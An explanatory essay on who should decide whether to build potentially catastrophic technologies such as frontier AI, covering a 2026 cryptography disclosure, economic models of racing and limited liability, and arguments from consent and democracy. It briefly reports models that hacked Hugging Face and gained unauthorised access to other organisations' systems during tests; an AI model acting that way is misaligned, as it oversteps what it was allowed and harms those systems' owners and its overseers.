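# Should private companies decide whether to develop potentially catastrophic technologies, and how can civil society influence them?

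## Who decides today whether a dangerous technology is built?

A technology is potentially catastrophic when its failure or misuse could do harm so large, or so hard to reverse, that the people who caused it could neither repair the damage nor pay for it. Nuclear weapons are a familiar example. A virus engineered in a laboratory is another, because nobody can recall it once it spreads and no laboratory could afford to compensate a continent. Most dangerous products do more limited harm. When a car has bad brakes, some people die, but the maker can recall the model and a court can set damages.

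Many of the people who build artificial intelligence consider it a potentially catastrophic technology. A handful of companies, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google, train the most capable AI models and are usually called frontier developers. Someone might use one of their models to do great damage, for instance by designing a biological weapon, or the developers might lose control of a model. Austin (2026) points out in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that the companies themselves warn of a nonzero chance that continued development leads to human extinction.

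AI companies cannot easily leave out a model's dangerous abilities. Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that stress-tests each new version of Claude, explained in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* that the abilities that let a model help make a biological weapon are usually the same ones that would let it help make vaccines. Some people doubt the companies' warnings. *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that when Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it had thwarted a cyberattack run largely by AI, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the company of scaring people so that regulation would wipe out open-source models, which anyone can download.

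### Five decisions

"Building" a dangerous technology covers at least five separate decisions: to research it, to train or build it, to use it inside the company, to release it, and to withhold it. Different people make these decisions, and outsiders learn about them at different times.

Team leaders at an AI company can largely decide, from week to week, which research questions get staff and computers, within budgets that management sets. Outsiders learn of the work when the company publishes it, which may be long afterwards or never.

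Training is the long computation that turns data into a working model, and is the counterpart of building the reactor or the bomb. A frontier training run costs so much that the chief executive and a few people around them tend to make the decision. No federal law in the United States requires them to ask anyone else. Congress had not passed a law dealing with AI as of October 2026, according to *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Customers and neighbours usually hear about a model once it exists. They also depend on the company to tell them when it halts training. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI said it had paused training for two weeks after its models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI software.

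As soon as a model is trained, the company's own staff can use it to write code, run experiments or look for security holes, long before customers have access. Managers decide on this internal use, and outsiders probably see less of this decision than of any other. They learn of it if the company reports it or if the model does something they notice. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had discovered four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The owners of those systems had no part in the decision to run the tests. A California law requires developers to report any loss of control over a model, but only after it has happened.

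Release is the decision everybody sees, and it can be partial, because a company chooses which customers get a model and which of its abilities they get. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would soon release a model named Astra broadly, and that Astra had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity. Only trusted testers would get the strongest hacking abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI therefore built the model, assessed how dangerous it was, and chose who could use those abilities.

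A company can also withhold a model, an ability or a discovery from everyone else. This is often done out of caution, but the company still has what it withholds, and outsiders learn of it only if the company discloses it or somebody leaks it.

Within a company, the chief executive normally makes the final decision on all five, though the board of directors can replace the chief executive. Until recently, almost nobody outside the company had a say. CBS News reported in late 2025 that Congress had required no safety testing of commercial AI, which left the companies and their leaders largely to police themselves.

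### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

A recent case shows how the five decisions fit together. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps bank transfers, passwords and private messages secret as they cross the internet. It relies on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, so anyone who finds a shortcut may be able to read or forge the protected data. That knowledge is dangerous in the wrong hands even if no machine is ever released.

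On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, working separately and testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics. They did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards published by the US standards institute NIST, which use different mathematics meant to withstand future quantum computers. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public. They did not name any algorithms or say whether they had both found the same weakness.

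The US government heard about the weaknesses first. The companies say they reported them "promptly", but they are keeping the exact dates of discovery secret, so nobody outside can check this. Some other businesses also heard before the public did. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a post by Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic. Prince confirmed that his firm had been briefed and could not yet share the details.

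Everyone else learned of the discoveries on 2 December, and only in outline. The National Security Agency told the operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, and mentioned that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting systems now in use. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the call. Those two laboratories gave their own account three days later.

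*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes official and corporate messages so mixed that even security experts struggled to judge how bad things were. Anthropic had added to the confusion on 30 November by announcing a different finding, a theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards themselves, which independent cryptographers considered impractical. According to the joint statement, the two matters are unrelated. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged, while shares in cybersecurity firms soared.

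In this case, both companies chose to research what their models could do against cryptography. They said they wanted to know before release, and that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Both companies had already trained the models, and the public still does not know which models they were. The models found the weaknesses during internal use, with no customers involved, so a rule that applied only when a product went on sale would have come too late.

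The two companies restricted access to the findings, kept their methods secret and tightened security around their most capable models. They say they are also adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models to prevent them from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Anthropic had made a different choice a few months earlier, in July 2026, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The paper describes how Claude helped researchers weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and attack a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use, which seems a sensible reason to publish that work and withhold the later findings.

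The companies describe "close consultation" with the government about what to disclose and when, so officials had at least some say. Whether they had a veto is unclear, since nobody has said what would have happened if the two sides had disagreed. There is also no sign that officials had a say in the earlier decisions to train the models and apply them to cryptography. In a statement on the same day, quoted by Caputo and colleagues, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton called it critical that the companies "act responsibly" and reminded them that they had promised to. His reliance on their promise suggests that he could not order them to do so. Neither company named the executive, board or committee that made its decisions.

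From what is publicly known, the two companies behaved rather well. They told the government, warned defenders and withheld the recipe. But this depended heavily on their own judgement. A more careless company would apparently have had much the same freedom to run the tests, and might have handled the results differently.

### "Who elected you?"

In an interview broadcast by the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in November 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies and a few people were making these decisions, and that this was one reason he had always favoured regulation. Rogelberg reports that when the interviewer, Anderson Cooper, asked who had elected him and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one." Ten months later, while still running Anthropic, he appeared on CBS again, and the summary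 of CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* gives his message as "We need to slow down".

Cooper's question has force because Amodei, unlike the unelected head of a shoe company, makes decisions that can bind people who never bought anything from his company. The question is about legitimacy, which is the right to make a decision that binds others, rather than the skill to make it well. A surgeon may know better than anyone which operation a patient needs, but still may not operate if the patient refuses. Similarly, even if Amodei were the best person to judge when a model is safe, that would not give him the right to decide for everyone else.

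When Politico asked Altman in October 2026 how his view of new AI rules differed from Anthropic's, he answered, "We believe that the world should accept some bad things happening". In return, he thinks, people get the technology's benefits and the freedom to use it. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports context that softens the remark. Altman said he would refuse a bargain that guaranteed no major hacks and no scams, because people will do far more good than harm with AI. He would accept "bounded risks" that people understand, but not "the really catastrophic risk". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* that he also rejected the idea that AI is so dangerous that one laboratory should hold it and share out the gains, calling that "a completely unacceptable trade-off". Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the rules it proposes would apply only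 to the most advanced models.

Altman has a real argument that spreading the technology widely prevents any single company from keeping it to itself. But while most people would accept small, understood risks and refuse enormous ones, at present the company that built a new model judges which kind it carries. Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make this tradeoff on the world's behalf. She makes the same complaint about the government officials who meet the companies in private, and moving a decision from a boardroom to a private meeting in Washington would not by itself make it legitimate.

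### The means of control

These decisions concern outsiders because they have what economists call externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people other than the one who decides, such as smoke from a factory. In the cryptography case, people who held bitcoin that week lost money because of a discovery they had no part in, and organisations all over the world must now pay to replace their encryption sooner than they had planned. Those organisations also benefit from the warning, since they might otherwise have learned of the problem through a theft.

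Societies have several ways to control dangerous technologies. Under prior approval, also called licensing, an activity may not begin until a public authority permits it. For example, a drug company cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it. Amodei has proposed a similar system for AI, in which a regulator modelled on the American aviation regulator could block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests. Liability lets an activity go ahead but imposes a legal duty to pay for any harm afterwards, as when an oil company pays to clean up its spill. This is difficult to apply to catastrophes, because they can cost more than anyone is able to pay.

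Self-regulation leaves the rules and their enforcement to the industry. An example is the accord that six AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes part of the terms as "police yourselves". American stockbrokers also largely regulate themselves, but a government agency oversees their regulator, as Austin notes, and no such agency oversees the AI companies.

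All of these involve companies, governments or both. Civil society means people who organise outside government and company management, such as campaign groups, unions, professional bodies, churches, or a residents' association fighting a planned reactor nearby. In the cryptography case, the companies consulted officials, and someone briefed at least one other large business. As far as anyone has disclosed, civil society found out on 2 December, at the same time as the general public.

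That leaves two questions. Should companies, a public authority, or some mixture of the two make these decisions? And what can people who work for neither do about decisions they often hear of only after the fact?

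## Why might a company take more risk than society would accept?

A company that builds a dangerous technology gets some of the benefit and suffers some of the harm. If its share of the harm is smaller than its share of the benefit, it can profit from a gamble that leaves the world worse off on average. This can happen even when its managers are careful and well-meaning, because managers usually weigh the company's own gains against its own losses.

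### A worked example

Suppose a company can start a project that will either succeed or fail disastrously. If it succeeds, the company earns $0.2 trillion and everyone else gains $3 trillion from things like cheaper goods and better medicines. If it fails, it causes $100 trillion of harm, roughly what the world produces in a year. The company has $1 trillion in assets and cannot lose more than that. These numbers are made up for illustration.

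Call the chance of failure p. The company gains on average if

0.2 × (1 − p) > 1 × p

which means that p must be below 0.2 / 1.2, or about 16.7%. Society as a whole, including the company, gains $3.2 trillion from success and loses $100 trillion from failure. It comes out ahead if

3.2 × (1 − p) > 100 × p

which means that p must be below 3.2 / 103.2, or about 3.1%. Between 3.1% and 16.7%, the company wants to go ahead and everyone else has good reason to want it stopped. At a 10% chance of failure, for example, the company expects to gain $80 billion while society expects to lose about $7 trillion.

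The company accepts more risk than society would because its losses are limited. It receives one sixteenth of the benefit but bears only one hundredth of the harm. If those shares were equal, the company's threshold would match society's. If it had to pay the full $100 trillion, it would go ahead only when the chance of failure was below 0.2%, which is far more cautious than society would want.

### A company cannot lose more than it has

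Lawyers call people "judgment proof" when they cannot pay what a court orders them to pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) worked out how this affects their behaviour. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 accident the same as a $30,000 one, since either would take everything. Similarly, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might consider a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. The utility may build the plant when it should not, and may then spend too little on safety.

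In Shavell's model, an owner who spends x on care has an accident with probability p(x), which falls as x rises. If an accident does harm h, society wants the owner to choose the x that minimises x + p(x)h. But an owner with assets y, who cares only about average outcomes and must pay for any accident, will minimise x + p(x)y. When y is much smaller than h, extra care saves the owner very little, and an owner with few enough assets takes no care.

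In the worked example, a safety measure that cut the chance of failure from 10% to 9% would be worth about $12 billion to the company and about $1 trillion to society. If the measure cost $50 billion, a company that counted only its own gains and losses would not buy it.

Shavell found the problem milder under a negligence rule, because an owner who has taken proper care then owes nothing. But courts have to know what proper care is, which is difficult with a new technology. There is also an exception in which judgment-proof owners take too much care. Money they spend on precautions might otherwise have gone to victims, so the precautions effectively cost them less. According to *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, this cannot happen where precautions only limit the damage and do not make the accident less likely.

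Shavell considers compulsory insurance as one remedy. The owner would pay a premium that reflected the full expected harm, and would drop activities that were not worth the premium. But no insurer could pay out $100 trillion, and if the insurer cannot see how careful the owner is, the insured owner may become less careful.

### Racing

Competition can lead companies to take even more risk. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. A disaster leaves every team with nothing, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, so no team in this model can shift the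 harm onto outsiders.

If two equally capable teams both choose full safety and the loser gets nothing, each has a 50% chance of the prize. If one team lowers its safety from 1 to 0.99, it is certain to win the race and has a 99% chance of surviving. The other team can then go down to 0.98, and so on until neither has any safety left. A team with a large lead in capability can be more cautious. Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. They were surprised to find that the danger also grows as the teams learn more about each other.

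A race can even remove the company's threshold. Suppose the company in the worked example expects a rival to build the same technology, and expects the overall chance of failure to be the same whether or not it joins in. Suppose also that failure would ruin them both. Holding back wouldn't reduce the company's risk of ruin, and going ahead would earn it money if all went well, so it would go ahead at any chance of failure below 100%.

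Some executives describe their own position in much this way. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes this exchange and examines why coordination is so hard. In the paper's model, two firms keep advancing until they choose to stop, and each advance adds to the risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits.

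If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both stop eventually, though perhaps later than a monopolist would. A firm considering stopping knows that its rival will notice and then prefer to stop too. But if firms learn of a rival's stop slowly enough, it can be rational for both to race forever, which makes disaster certain. If the firms have too little trust in each other's rationality, racing forever becomes the only outcome.

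Information about a rival therefore seems to increase risk in some cases and reduce it in others. A team that knows how capable its rival is can work out how much safety it must give up to win, while a team that can see its rival stop can more safely stop too. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, being able to see whether a rival has stopped can backfire when trust is moderate, because each firm is tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

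*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the view that racing to build artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, benefits the competitors. It argues that they may overestimate the prize and that racing makes their opponents more likely to race, so even a selfish competitor might do better by holding back. If this is right, part of the race is a mistake rather than something competition forces on companies, though companies that believe they have no choice will still race.

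### Five careful companies

Companies that have no wish to race can still go wrong if each decides alone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in a 2016 paper and named it the unilateralist's curse. Suppose a project is in fact too dangerous, and n companies are each able to carry it out. Every company studies the question honestly, but has a chance q of wrongly judging the project safe. A single mistake is enough for the project to go ahead. The chance that all n companies get it right is (1 − q)^n, so the chance that at least one gets it wrong is

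1 − (1 − q)^n

If five companies each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to develop a dangerous technology, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. The most optimistic company decides for all of them, because it can go ahead even if the other four hold back.

The formula assumes that the companies' mistakes are independent. Real AI companies read the same papers and hire one another's staff, so their mistakes probably overlap, which would put the true figure between 10% and 41%. Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people in this position should defer to the group in some way. If the five companies went ahead only when most of them judged the project safe, the chance of error would fall below 1%. Requiring all five to agree would be safer still, but then one overly pessimistic company could block a worthwhile project.

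### How fast would society want to go?

The worked example is a single yes-or-no bet, but society can also adopt a technology slowly and learn along the way. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how fast an economy should adopt a technology that raises growth but might turn out to be disastrous. In its main illustration, the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%. There is a 20% chance of a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. It would do damage worth one to five times the output of each sector using the new technology, and half of those sectors could not switch back to the old one.

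Every year without a disaster is mild evidence that none is coming, and twenty such years would lower the 20% chance of disaster to about 8%. It therefore makes sense to let the least dangerous sectors adopt the technology first and to add the others as confidence grows. On these numbers, full adoption takes about 40 years. It takes almost 60 if the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and because so much of its benefit lies in the future that a short delay loses relatively little.

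In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies decide when to adopt a technology by the same rule as society, but they count only the damage that falls on them, so they adopt it too early. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, AI disinformation on social media might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. A separate tax for each sector could in principle correct this, if regulators knew enough about the damage in each one. If they do not, they could still improve matters by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors for a while.

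The figure of 40 years depends on the model's inputs, so it should not be taken too literally. If the damage is smaller than what the sectors produce, a faster-growing technology calls for faster adoption. The model also assumes that society learns about the danger just by waiting, however little it uses the technology. Gans, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people learn about harms through use, and finds that this generally favours faster adoption, especially if they can reverse it. This seems right for small and frequent harms, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot, but using a technology is a poor way to learn about a catastrophe that nobody can undo.

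Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, leaves companies out and asks how much risk of human extinction a well-meaning planner should accept. In the simpler of two models, AI makes people 10% richer for each year it runs, but each year also carries a 1% chance of extinction. The planner should keep going until

v(c) = g / δ

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States v(c) is about 6 today, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and the average person consumes around $40,000. It rises as people get richer. Since g / δ is 10, the planner runs the AI until v(c) reaches 10.

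How long this takes depends on how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to people's wellbeing, the planner runs the AI for 40 years, makes people 55 times richer and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the value of extra money falls faster, as many economists assume, the planner may stop after about four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. And if the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio is only 5, so the planner never starts.

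The other model puts all the risk at the beginning. If the value of extra money declines at the faster rate, the planner accepts at most a 4.9% chance of extinction in exchange for 10% growth. Even infinite wealth raises this only to 7.1%, because consumption can benefit a person only up to a limit. Longer lives make up for the risk of death in a way that money does not, so if AI also halves the death rate and people live for 200 years instead of 100, the planner accepts up to a 29% chance of extinction for the same 10% growth.

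These results rest on debatable assumptions. Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, and many would disagree. The models also leave out the option of waiting until AI is safer. But they do show that the risk society would accept depends on how people value wealth, longer life and the survival of humanity. The threshold might be 2% or 30%. Jones adds that poor people, who have the most to gain from extra income, may accept gambles that rich people would refuse. A company that goes ahead makes the decision for everyone, even though people disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

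In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones estimated the best level of spending on prevention. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death should be worth about $100,000 to the average American, more than a year's output per person. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of national output a year, even without counting future generations. In about a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was small or the money did little to reduce it. No company has a commercial reason to spend anything close to the average, since almost everyone it would protect is outside the company.

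### Could companies build too little instead?

Innovators usually keep very little of the value they create. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) estimates that they kept only about 2.2% of it in the United States between 1948 and 2001, with most of the rest going to consumers through lower prices. As a result, a company will turn down many projects that would benefit society. For example, it would reject a perfectly safe project that cost $0.3 trillion to develop and earned it $0.2 trillion, even if everyone else would gain $3 trillion. The world would miss out on a net gain of $2.9 trillion.

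This is a serious objection to the idea that companies always build too much, but it applies mainly to fairly safe projects. If the company in the worked example kept only 2.2% of the total benefit, it would earn about $70 billion from success instead of $200 billion. Its risk threshold would fall from 16.7% to 6.6%, which is still about twice society's.

The size of the possible harm matters more. On the original numbers, and assuming that courts make the company pay whatever it can, the company is more cautious than society if the harm is below $16 trillion and takes too much risk if the harm is above that. So the same company could be too cautious about a new battery but take too much risk with a technology that might wreck the world economy.

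### Would fear or reputation hold companies back?

Executives and their children would die in an extinction along with everyone else, so the $1 trillion limit on losses understates what executives have at stake. But the racing models already assume that a disaster ruins the racers, and the racers can still choose to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar outcome, in which players deploy their technology early however large the catastrophe might be.

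Executives also stand to gain more than most people if the technology succeeds. The head of a successful AI company might become enormously rich and famous, while a farmer in Kenya might see a modest rise in income, even though both risk their lives. By Jones's reasoning, someone who is already rich should care less about getting richer, which would make them more cautious. But many catastrophes would fall well short of extinction, and rich people may be better able to escape them.

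Reputation might restrain companies too. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy one another's safety practices to attract staff and customers. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies soon become much more interested in it. This is his account of his own company, but talented staff plausibly have this kind of influence. He also accepts that commercial pressure towards a race to the bottom is "very real", and he wants legislation as well.

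Reputation restrains companies best when outsiders can see what they are getting. Customers notice if a chatbot insults them, but they cannot tell whether the model behind it has a 1% or a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and companies do little to help them find out. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment (AI pursuing goals that people did not intend). The sample left out several leading developers that were not publicly listed. The worked example already counts the loss of reputation, because a company's good name is part of its $1 trillion value.

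### What chance of failure do experts expect?

All of these calculations need a value for p, and nobody has a reliable one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent attempt. It used a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk for the following five years.

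The experts estimated, on average, that if companies and governments add no new safety measures, AI systems with dangerous capabilities have a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks have a 21% chance. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance. They estimated that practical and affordable safety measures would lower the two highest figures to 12% each. They also rated racing between developers as a separate risk, with a 16.6% chance of catastrophe without new measures and 7% with them.

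Comparing these figures with the 3.1% threshold does not show that society should stop. The study counted more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, and $100 billion is a thousandth of the harm in the worked example. A company with $1 trillion could pay for a disaster of that size. The figures for different categories can't meaningfully be added together because the categories overlap. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than other experts, and that their panel had no record of accurate forecasting.

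Earlier forecasting tournaments produced much lower estimates, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but for much worse disasters. In one of them, a disaster had to kill at least 800 million people to count. Society would also accept less risk of such a disaster. At $1 million per life, a tenth of the American figure, 800 million deaths amount to $800 trillion of harm, and the benefits in the worked example would justify at most a 0.4% chance of failure.

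The experts agreed more about who is exposed than about how large the danger is. They judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable, and gave them little responsibility for preventing harm. They assigned most of it to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

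## Do the people exposed to a risk have a right to decide on it?

Even if a company weighed a risk correctly, a person who might die as a result could object that nobody asked them. In the worked example, a project with a 2% chance of failure leaves society about $1.1 trillion better off on average, so a company that counted everyone's gains and losses would go ahead despite that objection.

*Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) describes how residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tyres of self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets in 2018. One car had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy. The boy's father said he did not want to be the company's "real-world mistake", and his wife said nobody had asked them whether they wanted to take part.

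Four arguments support the residents' complaint. Each has a different weak point.

### Consent and fair shares

People cannot each have a right to veto every risk that others impose on them, as Sven Ove Hansson explains in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004). Every driver puts pedestrians at some risk, and everyone who heats a house with coal slightly harms the neighbours' health. If each of us had a veto, we would block one another and create what he calls "a society of stalemates". But it also seems wrong to allow a risk just because its total benefits exceed its total harms. A polluting factory might make a country richer while people living nearby bore the whole health risk and got little of the money.

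Hansson looks for a rule between these two. He starts by allowing risks that people impose on one another for their mutual benefit, as drivers do. This is too narrow, because you may live beside a factory whose product you never use, while a stranger lives beside one that makes something you do use. He therefore lets people exchange different risks through a wider social system, provided that it benefits each of them. But such a system could still give all the dangerous jobs to a lower class that was barely better off than it would be outside society, so Hansson adds that the system must be fair. His rule leads to this argument:

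1. Everyone has a right not to have others put them at risk, though a good enough reason can override it.
2. A reason is good enough only if the risk belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.
3. A company that develops a potentially catastrophic technology puts almost everyone at risk, and nobody has shown that each of them gets a fair share of the benefits.
4. So the company may not go ahead until someone shows this.

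An average gain of $1.1 trillion does not meet this standard, because the company has to justify the risk to each person. Averages are a better guide when a society makes many similar decisions, as with safety equipment in cars, because good and bad outcomes even out. Hansson points out that this does not happen with a nuclear war.

However, the argument does not quite establish a right to decide. Hansson's rule requires a fair system, but not that the people at risk choose it. A company that paid everyone on Earth a large dividend might satisfy the rule without asking anyone. People also disagree about what is fair, and the rule does not specify who should judge.

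### Everyone affected

A maxim in the Roman emperor Justinian's law code gives an answer: "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, follow this idea to the present. In 2007 the political philosopher Robert Goodin argued for a very broad version, in which everyone in the world gets a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might possibly affect them. He included people who are only possibly affected because the outcome of a decision determines whom it actually affects, and the outcome depends on who gets to vote. For a dangerous technology, the argument runs:

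1. Everyone whose interests a decision might affect should have a say in it.
2. A decision to build a potentially catastrophic technology might affect everyone alive.
3. So everyone alive should have a say in it.

Dahl and Goodin apply the principle to governments, but many other writers extend it to companies and even individuals. Fung and Gray illustrate this with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. This gives some countries milder weather but brings worse storms to others. Neither Texas nor the federal government stops him, and the countries he harms have no democratic way to object.

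The first premise is broad. Robert Dahl, the political scientist whom many credit with the modern version, thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion available, but he also saw that it could support far-reaching claims. People who pay more tax might claim more votes, and a friend in Latin America told him, half seriously, that people there should be able to vote in American elections. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, add that any complete version must specify which interests count and whether a decision must actually, probably or only possibly affect them.

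These problems are less serious for catastrophes. Survival is clearly an important enough interest to count, and extinction would affect everyone about equally, so there is little reason to give some people more votes than others. But stopping a technology affects people too. Someone with a disease that AI might help to cure has a large stake in going ahead. The principle therefore supports giving a say to both the people a technology puts at risk and the people who would lose out if it were stopped, but it doesn't support giving either group a veto.

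A rival principle gives the vote only to people whom a law binds. It would exclude most people from decisions about training an AI model, since the company that trains it commands nobody outside the company. But Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, find serious difficulties even in the best version of this principle and conclude that the broader principle has to supplement it.

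### Living at someone else's discretion

Philip Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, is concerned with what powerful people could do, even if they never do it. He compares a choice to a set of open doors. If a doorkeeper can shut any of them at will, you depend on the doorkeeper's goodwill even while every door stays open. In Roman thought, as Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, recalls, a slave was completely unfree however much latitude the master allowed. Pettit calls this kind of unfreedom domination. Applied to risk, his view gives a third argument:

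1. People are unfree if someone else can interfere with their important choices at will and with impunity, even if that never happens.
2. A company that decides alone whether to run a catastrophic risk has this power over everyone the catastrophe could reach.
3. A free society protects its members from such power.
4. So the public should control the company's decision.

Maheshwari and Nyholm use this idea to explain what was wrong in Chandler. The residents had much less power than the company, could not easily escape the risk, and had no control over the people who imposed it. Companies had moved their tests from states such as California to Arizona, which had laxer rules, and no law required anyone to consult the residents. A global catastrophe would be even harder to escape than a car trial in one town.

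Pettit's argument applies even to companies that behave well, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the cryptography findings.

The second premise is the doubtful one. A doorkeeper controls which door you can go through, whereas an AI company that risks a disaster isn't trying to steer anyone's choices. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that whoever imposes a risk takes away a safe option, such as walking safely in your own neighbourhood, and leaves a riskier one. That implies that anyone who throws a frisbee in a park dominates the people nearby, at least slightly. Maheshwari and Nyholm accept this and say that the benefits of frisbee and driving can outweigh the domination. A company could say the same about AI, and we would again have to argue about whether the benefits are large enough and who should judge.

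Pettit recognises that a state strong enough to restrain companies could also dominate people. He wants citizens to share control of the state equally, so that those who dislike a law can blame tough luck rather than a government hostile or indifferent to them. In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Simpson (2017) objects that a people strong enough to resist its government is also strong enough to dominate any individual. Pettit answers that only complaints against the government could attract enough support for people to use this power.

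### Whether to build it at all

The fourth argument comes from the philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House adviser Alex Pascal. Lazar and Pascal, in *AGI and Democracy* (2024), argue roughly as follows about artificial general intelligence (AGI):

1. In a democracy, people govern together as equals, at least through their representatives.
2. AGI could change the economy, politics and culture more than any earlier invention.
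3. AGI is not inevitable, so building it is a choice.
4. At present, a few people at a few companies are making that choice.
5. So democracies should decide whether they want AGI before anyone builds it.

Lazar and Pascal think safety rules are necessary, but that a debate about safety rules alone leaves out the first question, which is whether to build AGI at all. They would want a vote even on an AGI that was safe and obedient, because if it governed better than people do, people might hand it one public task after another until elections decided very little.

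The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) makes the same point in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*. He quotes Amodei as saying that AI needs "to be governed by legitimate democratic processes", and replies that any such process would begin by deciding whether to build AI.

It is less clear why the decision has to be explicit. If representatives may govern for the people, they may also choose to leave something alone. Congress could have restricted AGI and has not, which might count as permission. But inaction is weak evidence of permission, because a legislature may also do nothing when it is deadlocked or has not understood the issue. In those cases, opponents have no decision to challenge and no votes to hold against legislators.

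The third premise is also less secure for one country than for the world. Lazar and Pascal cite human cloning as proof that societies can slow or stop a technology. But a country that refuses to build AGI may still have to live with AGI that another country builds.

### Openness and authority

Companies can reply that they already explain themselves and consult the public. In January 2026 Anthropic published a 79-page "constitution" that describes the values it wants Claude to have and the reasons for them. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) admires the document and calls it transparent, since anyone can read what the company intends. But he distinguishes transparency from legitimacy, which would require democratic authorisation, since publishing rules does not make a company accountable to the people who live under them.

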